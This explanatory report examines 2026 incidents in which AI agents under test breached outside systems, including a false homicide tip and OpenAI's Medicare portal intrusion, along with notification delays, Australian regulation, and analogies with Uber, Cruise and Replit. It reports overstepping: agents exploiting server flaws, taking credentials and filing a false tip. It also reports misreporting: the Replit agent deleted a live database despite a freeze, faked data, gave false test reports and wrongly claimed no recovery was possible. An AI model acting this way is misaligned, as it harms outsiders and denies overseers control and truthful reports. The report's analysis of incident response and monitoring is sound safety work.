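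Anthropic's report of 9 October, summarized in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, covers the practice form that failed to load but does not name the agency. The form's link to the visa applications is therefore probable but unconfirmed.

The police tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that one page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and that the model filled in the form there. The model claimed to have seen someone matching "the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

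The agent arguably did what Anthropic had asked. Its instructions prohibited logging in and giving out personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic had no contractor to share the blame with, and it should have expected that an agent allowed to act on random pages would eventually find a form with a real recipient.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took nine days to tell them after it noticed the tip, which is the hardest part of the delay to defend because the company had told the victims of the July breaches within three. It contacted the police and the State Department on consecutive days just before it published its report, which suggests that it held the notices back until the report was nearly ready. Anthropic also told the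 police that it ended the automated test after finding the tip, so the test may still have been running ten weeks after it went wrong.

The report also describes similar cases. Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands and finish a calculation, and Mythos 5 twice gained access to public data that the owners charge for. Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal and says many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

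### What Anthropic halted and what it resumed

Anthropic stopped several kinds of work during 2026, for different lengths of time:

| What Anthropic stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to its main training environments | April, for about a month | It rebuilt the system and recertified repaired environments before using them |
| Cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July | Internal and external ones were running again by 31 August |
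| Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | For several weeks after the incidents | Most had resumed by 31 August, with some environments still awaiting review or a better monitor |
| Live internet access for all internal evaluations | Announced 9 October | The ban lasts until Anthropic confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour |

Before restarting its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet connections, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved the riskiest tests into stronger sandboxes. It then asked every outside organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept certain conditions. Testers should run tests offline by default and check the settings before each one. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, confirm that the task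 can be solved, and monitor the runs live.

One condition that comes directly from the breaches is that prompts should now state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be wrong. Claude's instructions had falsely said there was no internet, and Claude treated this as a reason to think that the real companies it found were part of a simulation.

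These conditions are specific enough for an outsider to check, unlike a general promise to improve. But Anthropic decided for itself, before any independent review, when they were good enough to restart the tests. Its 31 August post announcing that the tests had resumed still referred to three breaches. The restriction on internet access also came in stages. It covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations until the October cases showed that an ordinary web task could also go wrong.

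Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident dates, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. This is considerably more freedom than OpenAI allowed its investigators in August. It would let METR ask staff whether anyone had noticed strange traffic before 23 July.

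## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI's late notice led to a government review, a parliamentary hearing and a promise of new law, whereas Anthropic's late notices to American authorities drew complaints.

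### A question about skin medicines

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the task as researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI sets its models many such questions to teach them to find and analyse public information, and expects them to answer from published statistics.

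The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC).

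Researchers normally use the portal to look up aggregate figures. When it blocked the agent from certain information, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. OpenAI later said the agent then ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The agent also looked through source code, still searching for the spending figure.

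OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal does not hold individuals' private data, which makes this claim more believable than most such assurances. The information the agent took has since become public, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

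The agent apparently was not sandboxed, since its task required it to search the web. The protection of websites therefore depended on the agent stopping when it was denied access. About three weeks before the Medicare break-in, a team at OpenAI had seen other agents using the internet without permission, but nothing published shows that anyone there noticed the break-in as it happened. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead.

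### The email of 10 September

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for other victims. Its security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia another 29 days later, at an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public.

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the email's opening, which reported "a security vulnerability identified during our review", and notes that the email ended with "Best". OpenAI went on to explain that its model had used the vulnerability, and offered a briefing and evidence. But the opening reads like an ordinary report of a software flaw, and the agency seems to have taken it as one. Four days later, its head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability".

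Services Australia was also slow. Staff check the inbox only once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). They began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). He said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

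HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach. If he did, he missed an easy chance to tell the deputy prime minister in person. Otherwise, OpenAI had failed for about three weeks to escalate a break-in at a foreign government's website to its chief executive.

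Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's did not meet this standard. OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it "should have handled our response better".

Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry into AI on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologized again and told the hearing, "Our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, so it may find more victims.

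Kwon said OpenAI had used the inbox because it treated the breach as a technical matter. He accepted that the company should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which relays The Guardian's report. His explanation is plausible, since security researchers routinely report flaws to such addresses. But they usually describe a weakness they found, whereas OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent.

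### Whether to investigate before telling the victim

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. There are decent reasons to investigate first. An automated search through billions of runs will produce errors, and an agent may overstate in its transcript what it achieved. A false alarm can send a government security team looking for a break-in that never happened. A company may also fear having to retract its first statement.

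But after four weeks of checking, Services Australia still did not have an accurate account. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its public post 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have meant different things by the word, or it may have learned more in between. Either way, an agency that is told its passwords are safe has less reason to change them, and it is unclear when Services Australia learned otherwise.

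Delay can also cause the victim to lose evidence, because many organizations delete system logs after a set period. Those logs may be the only independent record of what an intruder did. There is no sign that Services Australia lost any logs this way, but it began investigating twelve weeks after the break-in. Without the logs, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

A victim also cannot contain a breach it does not know about. If OpenAI had told Services Australia in August, the agency could have closed the hole four weeks sooner, although the agent had finished long before then. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. No published account suggests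 that anyone else used this hole, but OpenAI could not have known that in August, and one of its own models had already found the hole while looking up a statistic.

A preliminary notice would have dealt with most of this. On 13 August OpenAI could have told Services Australia that one of its agents appeared to have run commands on the statistics server on 18 June, and that it did not yet know everything the agent had read. It could have asked the agency to keep its logs and treat any password on the server as exposed, and promised to call again within a few days. OpenAI would not have had to retract any of this, because it would have claimed only what it knew.

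A laboratory can limit false alarms by having a person read the transcript and sending a notice only if the agent probably got in. This review should take hours or a few days, even if working out everything the agent touched takes weeks. The victim can then do part of the checking, often faster than the laboratory could. Services Australia, using OpenAI's description, confirmed the vulnerability within about a day of starting its validation.

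OpenAI had already seen early notification work in July, when it contacted Hugging Face having barely begun its own investigation. It is hard to see why a government agency should have waited four weeks to hear about a much smaller incident, unless its size made it seem less urgent.

Early information can still mislead the public. When the breach became public, Marles said that the agents' dealings with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI's post a few days later cast doubt on that. A model had used a public mapping tool to obtain system settings and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents had also used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, although OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that material should have been accessible. The company later added a fourth site,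 a record of bushfires. But Marles was speaking two weeks after OpenAI's email and six weeks after OpenAI's discovery, so the case supports sending regular updates rather than delaying the first notice.

The recipient also has to be ready. A preliminary notice sent to the same inbox on 13 August might have waited a day or two and then taken another week to reach ministers. This possible delay is a reason to telephone the agency's security team as well, and to fix the government's own procedures, as the review set out to do.

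Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" and would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

### The law Australia has announced

Australia was planning to regulate AI before the government knew about the Medicare breach. The government had dropped the idea of a dedicated AI law in 2025, but Albanese later promised legislation for early 2027, mostly to deal with data centres, copyright and jobs. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* covers that announcement. The breach gave the government a reason to add safety rules and a regulator.

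On 10 November the government released the 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review, led by the prime minister's department, and accepted all of them. It did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check that claim or see how the reviewers explained the government's failure to notice the break-in.

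Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the government published no draft legislation. The measures stood at different stages at the beginning of December:

| Measure | Stage | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting of cyber incidents, and compulsory reporting of ransom payments within 72 hours | Enacted in 2024 | How far the voluntary scheme suits a company whose own agent did the damage |
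| Duty on frontier AI companies to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" | Announced; the government is writing the legislation | The deadline, and which companies and models it covers |
| AI safety regulator, independent evaluation of models and security controls during development | Announced; the government is writing the legislation | Thresholds and starting date |
| "Significant penalties" | Announced | Amounts |
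| New criminal offences | Recommended for consideration | Whether to create them, and in what form |

The government expected to finish its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the new regulator will be part of that legislation. The regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would provide technical expertise.

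The reporting duty would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Its effect would depend largely on when the deadline starts. OpenAI's four weeks of "validating" might have been legal if the deadline runs from when a company confirms a breach. If it runs from the first reasonable suspicion, a company will have to send something like a preliminary notice. The same problem arises under American and European laws that already set deadlines.

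It is also unclear whom a company would have to tell. Piper Alderman describes a duty to notify the government, while HeadTopics describes a deadline for informing affected parties. In the Medicare case the government was the affected party, but if the law required only a report to the government, a private company in Hugging Face's position could be left waiting to learn that it had been affected.

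Companies may report incidents sooner if the regulator cannot easily use the reports against them. According to TechRepublic's *Australia Passes Groundbreaking Cyber Security Law*, the 2024 Cyber Security Act restricts how officials may use information that organizations volunteer about an incident. The reviewers recommended exploring protections for reports of AI incidents and near misses, and HeadTopics reports that companies making timely reports should receive some protection from penalties. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not address limits on how officials may use reported information.

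The possible criminal offences are the least settled part. One option is to punish "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The "failure to prevent" offence would deal with the precautions a company took before a breach, so it would not punish OpenAI's late email, which the reporting duty would have to cover.

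Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, but nobody has established whether OpenAI broke the law in this case. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could then choose whether to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their support is useful because neither company can now easily argue that mandatory reporting is unworkable in principle. But they expressed it a month before the government announced its plans, when there was no deadline or penalty for them to object to.

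## Earlier cases outside the laboratories: Uber, Cruise and a Replit user

Self-driving cars injured people on public roads several years before AI agents began breaking into other people's servers, so prosecutors and regulators have already decided whom to hold responsible for two of those accidents. A manager at Uber warned executives days before one of the company's test cars killed someone. Cruise got into trouble for what it told a regulator after its accident. The third case, from 2025, involves a customer of the software company Replit who kept using an agent he already knew was unreliable.

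### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran Uber's self-driving tests, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) reports that he wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup driver or the technology. Corbett (2018) notes in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that the outlet checked its story with current and former Uber employees.

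Miller complained that several backup drivers had not been properly vetted or trained, and that drivers who repeatedly made mistakes kept their jobs. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (2018) highlights one of his examples, a car that left the road in Pittsburgh and drove along the sidewalk. MyJoyOnline reports that he wanted Uber to stop testing after accidents and to cut its fleet by as much as 85%.

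Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its drivers told investigators that they routinely saw people do this.

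The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and it did not warn the driver until that second had passed.

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a reputation to protect, but a British research centre that staged the crash with a dummy also found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

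So preventing a crash depended on the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did watch showed 18 drivers breaking the company's rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. By the month before the crash, it had good evidence that drivers got bored and looked at their phones. Investigators found no sign that anybody had checked Vasquez's footage.

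The NTSB's figures are hard to reconcile with one of Miller's claims. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the 18 months before Herzberg's death. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. Miller may also have been counting accidents that happened while a human was driving, which those records leave out. Uber may have recorded fewer accidents than he knew about, or he may have exaggerated. But he was right about the drivers and the company's supervision of them, which was the most important weakness in Tempe.

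Miller's email resembles the emails that two OpenAI employees sent to executives before the Hugging Face breach. All were general warnings about supervision, and none predicted the particular event. Miller's was harder to set aside because it included steps that Uber's executives could have ordered the same day. They had only five days before the crash, and no large organization could retrain hundreds of drivers in that time. But they could have parked most of the cars, given that Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash.

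When the tests resumed in December 2018, Uber had put the second person back in the car, left Volvo's braking on and set up a safety department separate from the engineers. It had also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee report a problem and ask for testing to stop, though someone else had to agree to the stop.

### Why the driver took the blame

In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Sheila Polk, decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but her letter gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) explains that she was handling the case because the prosecutor for the county that includes Tempe had a conflict of interest, having taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, and Polk sent the file back to that prosecutor, advising him to find out what the person in the driver's seat would or should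 have seen. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

Vasquez was the only person charged. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

She had failed at her job. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. In ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, her lawyers say she was reading work messages on her work phone, not watching the programme. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the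 crash or at least make it less severe.

But the NTSB also called such inattention a typical effect of watching a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Research consistently finds that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the machine improves. Uber gave her a task that most people eventually do badly, then took away her partner and did not check how she was doing. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

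That ranking partly explains why the blame fell on her. Her failure was the last one before the impact, and it is easy to imagine her preventing the crash by looking up. The decisions to switch off Volvo's braking and to send drivers out alone came months earlier, and either might have done no harm if the other had gone differently.

The evidence favoured the company as well. A camera had recorded Vasquez's face for the whole trip, but none had recorded the meetings at which managers decided to use one driver. Several people had probably shared in that decision, and showing what an executive understood about a risk takes internal documents and witnesses. According to Phoenix New Times, Vasquez's lawyers alleged that the police had left much of their investigation to Uber and had not followed up a call from a whistleblower. Morrison argued for her in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New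 Determination of Probable Cause* that the state had not presented its evidence to the grand jury fairly. These are a defendant's claims and no court has confirmed them, but it is risky to rely on the company's help when only its engineers can read the data.

Arizona requires drivers to take care not to hit pedestrians and forbids them to watch videos at the wheel. The state had no comparable process for approving a company's test plans, and no federal standard required emergency braking, so Uber broke none by switching off Volvo's system. It was therefore much easier for a prosecutor to identify rules that Vasquez had broken than rules that Uber had broken.

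Timing may have mattered too. Polk cleared Uber more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture, the fullest public account of what Uber had done. The driver was charged after those findings. Polk called her review very thorough, and she may have known most of the facts already.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over its behavior, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

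The people at OpenAI most exposed to the same treatment are the on-call responders who advised on 27 June that the tests could continue. They were the last people known to have looked at the problem before the store collapsed, and their advice is on record. Other people had decided to run the tests without classifiers and outside the automated monitoring, and to give responders no simple way to stop the tests. Users are in a similar position when OpenAI's session monitor prompts them to decide whether a paused model should continue.

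Unlike Vasquez, who had seconds to act and had stopped watching, the responders were paying attention, understood much of what they saw, and had days to change their minds or ask somebody more senior. Their advice was therefore more of a considered decision than her glance at a phone, and their managers had far more opportunity to step in. No independent agency has investigated OpenAI as the NTSB investigated Uber. The outsiders who read the agents' transcripts did so at OpenAI's invitation and within limits it set.

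### Cruise's report to the regulator

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, according to KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024). The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was critically injured.

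A human driver had caused the first collision, and many people would have forgiven Cruise for the second. The dragging was Cruise's own fault, and the company left it out of its account.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what happened next. The following morning, Cruise employees discussed the crash in a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the report had to cover events before, during and after the crash. The same day it gave NHTSA a copy of the full video. Ten days after the crash it filed another report and still did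 not correct its account.

NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day. Cruise could say that it had hidden nothing, since anyone who watched the video to the end would see the woman being dragged. But giving officials the video was not the same as telling them about the dragging, because an official who has just heard a summary that sounds complete has little reason to look for a worse event.

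Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. It blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators, and did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive. The Justice Department's inquiry became public in January 2024 (Liedtke, 2024). That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

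The consequences came from several authorities:

| Authority | Action | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 | The cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| NHTSA | Fined Cruise $1.5 million, September 2024 | It had not fully reported the crash |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | It had filed a false report |

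California suspended Cruise's permit, though some accounts, including Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024), call it "revoked". Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it while the company keeps certain promises. Cruise had to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The prosecutors counted in Cruise's favour that the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there.

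Cruise received both federal penalties, $2 million in total, for its report of the crash, which it could have corrected by adding a sentence. No federal authority charged Cruise with driving over the woman or dragging her. Cruise did reach a private settlement with her, and California based its suspension partly on the behaviour of the cars. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines. The company halted its operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

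OpenAI's email to Services Australia had a similar fault, because its opening made a break-in look like an ordinary software flaw. But Cruise had a legal duty to file a full report with a regulator that was already asking questions, and it admitted that it intended to influence the inquiry. OpenAI does not appear to have had such a duty to Australia, and nobody has shown that it meant to mislead.

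Cruise also knew that others could contradict its account, because a woman was in hospital, emergency crews had freed her, and a camera had filmed everything. When an agent breaks into a server, the only complete record may be in the laboratory's own files, so the laboratory could leave out the worst part with a much smaller chance of being caught.

### The standing order on crash reports

Prosecutors could charge Cruise over its report because NHTSA had required it to file one. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing general order to companies that make or operate automated vehicles. It covers cars that drive themselves and also cars with driver assistance that controls both steering and speed while a human supervises. NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect in June 2025:

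| | Original rule | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Which crashes count | Those in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact | No change |
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after the company has notice, with an update after ten days | Five days after notice |
| Minor crashes of self-driving cars | Monthly report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
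| Driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious result is that a car needs towing | Reportable | No longer reportable |

A crash is serious if, for example, it kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an air bag.

The trigger is the best-designed part of the order because a company must report once it knows that a crash happened and that the system had been on. It doesn't first have to decide whether its software was at fault, which could take months and which it would rather not admit. The 30-second window stops a company from excluding a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. "Notice" includes information from any source, even an unproven allegation in the press, so the deadline can start before the company has confirmed anything. Under such a rule, OpenAI would clearly have missed the deadline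 by spending four weeks "validating" the Medicare break-in.

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets that anyone can download. Researchers and journalists use them to look for patterns, and the agency uses them to choose what to investigate.

The data have serious weaknesses, several of which NHTSA points out. The spreadsheets give the number of crashes but not the miles driven, so a company with many cars looks worse than a company with few. Two companies may report the same crash. A manufacturer whose cars send it data automatically learns of more crashes, and so reports more, than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the written description of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so.

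Some crash reports also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had submitted many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The company also writes the description of its own crash, so the order depends on companies reporting honestly, which Cruise did not do. NHTSA can punish a false account once it discovers one, but it will not always have a video to check the account against, as it had in Cruise's case.

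The five-day deadline gives a company time to write a better first report, and one day was probably too short for a careful one. But software with a dangerous fault may keep driving for most of a week before a regulator hears about it. Haste does not explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its first report. The company knew about the dragging before it filed anything, and left this out again in a report filed by the tenth day.

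The order also applies only after a crash. After the Tempe investigation, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety plan before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied to that recommendation, but the order it issued the following year does not require such plans.

For AI agents, the most useful feature to borrow is a deadline that runs from notice of an incident rather than from its confirmation. But a car crash happens at one place and time, and somebody other than the manufacturer usually sees it. The companies that Anthropic's agents broke into noticed nothing, and Anthropic itself did not know for months. A duty that begins with notice would have required nothing of Anthropic until July 2026. It would also slightly favour a laboratory that never searched its transcripts, so any such duty for agents would have to include a duty to look for incidents.

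### The Replit user

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions, so people who cannot program can make working applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent about twelve days building an application with it and posted publicly about his progress.

The Replit user was enthusiastic at first, and ran up more than $600 in extra charges within a few days. By about the eighth day he was complaining that the agent overwrote code without permission, covered up faults with invented data and gave him false reports about its tests. He kept using it, but told it to make no further changes without his approval, and repeated some of his instructions in capital letters. The agent then deleted the application's live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as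 many companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and made a catastrophic error. It also told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked.

Most of this comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The agent's confession is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The false claim about the backup was more harmful than the confession, because a less persistent user would have believed it and given up.

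Lemkin had better warning than almost anyone at OpenAI in June 2026, because he had caught the agent lying and had written it down. After that, a sensible user should stop relying on the agent's own reports, keep a separate copy of anything valuable, and let the agent work only on a test version. Lemkin could also have stopped. He was careless to continue, and he risked losing several days of work that he had come to enjoy.

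But there was a limit to what he could have done while still using the product. His freeze was only an instruction typed into a conversation. Replit had not given him a switch to lock the live database, and at the time it did not firmly separate that database from the test version the agent also worked on. Professional programmers routinely keep the two apart. Replit was selling to people who might never have heard of the practice, so it had even more reason to separate them on its customers' behalf.

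Masad seems to have agreed. He wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and he offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating test and live databases automatically. It also worked on making restoration easier and on a mode that let the agent discuss the software without changing it. These were ordinary engineering measures that did not depend on making the model more honest.

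Replit owed him at least those measures and an accurate account of what he could restore. One customer who sees an agent ignore an instruction cannot tell whether this is a rare accident, but the vendor can compare thousands of sessions. If many customers report the same behavior, the vendor has been warned. No public source shows how many such complaints Replit had received before July 2025.

Anthropic later made it a rule that prompts should state limits as orders. Lemkin had stated his limits that way, and the agent still broke them. An instruction can at best make bad behaviour less likely, and withholding a password the agent needs will stop it more reliably.

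Lemkin mostly endangered his own project, and people may take risks with their own property that they may not take with a stranger's. The laboratories' agents damaged outsiders who had not agreed to any risk. A laboratory is also both the user and the vendor. Like Lemkin, OpenAI saw its agents misbehave, but it had also built the sandbox, held the logs of every session and could retrain the model or switch it off. Lemkin could fairly say that Replit should have protected him from the consequences of continuing, but OpenAI had no vendor to blame for its own decision to continue.

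## How a warning becomes a decision to stop

Jason Lemkin alone had to notice that his Replit agent was misbehaving, decide what that meant and switch it off. In an AI laboratory, these jobs are split between different people and software. A warning passes through detection, triage, paging and a decision to pause. The laboratory then has to contain the incident, preserve the evidence, tell those affected, find the cause and approve a restart. At OpenAI in May and June 2026, detection worked at least twice, and the failures came at later stages.

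Two sets of rules for this chain appeared after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI set out its own in the August technical report. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA followed on 16 October with ten voluntary practices, which the NSA lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The National Law Review summarizes them stage by stage:

| Stage | Practices | Main recommendations |
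|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give agents as little access as possible, build ways to stop them quickly, score severity and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Watch the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep models and logs, stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents |
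| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Restart only after testing every safeguard |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell victims, meet legal duties and share lessons |

The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A laboratory that accepts this has to plan for its sandbox to fail, so the later stages matter as much as the first.

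### Detection, triage and paging

Software does most of the detecting, because nobody can read the output of thousands of agents. It fails when it isn't monitoring the place where an agent misbehaves, as in OpenAI's July tests. The agencies suggest planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches something it should not be able to reach. The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. OpenAI's experience supports him, since the alert of 19 July, which finally led the company to the breach, came from a tool that detected unusual identity-related requests.

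In triage, on-call staff decide what an alert means and how serious it is. This takes more than one kind of expertise. A security engineer will recognize a network scan but may not know whether it is odd for an agent to leave notes for other agents. An alignment researcher may know that but miss the significance of the scan. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and plans to specify which teams must take part in a response.

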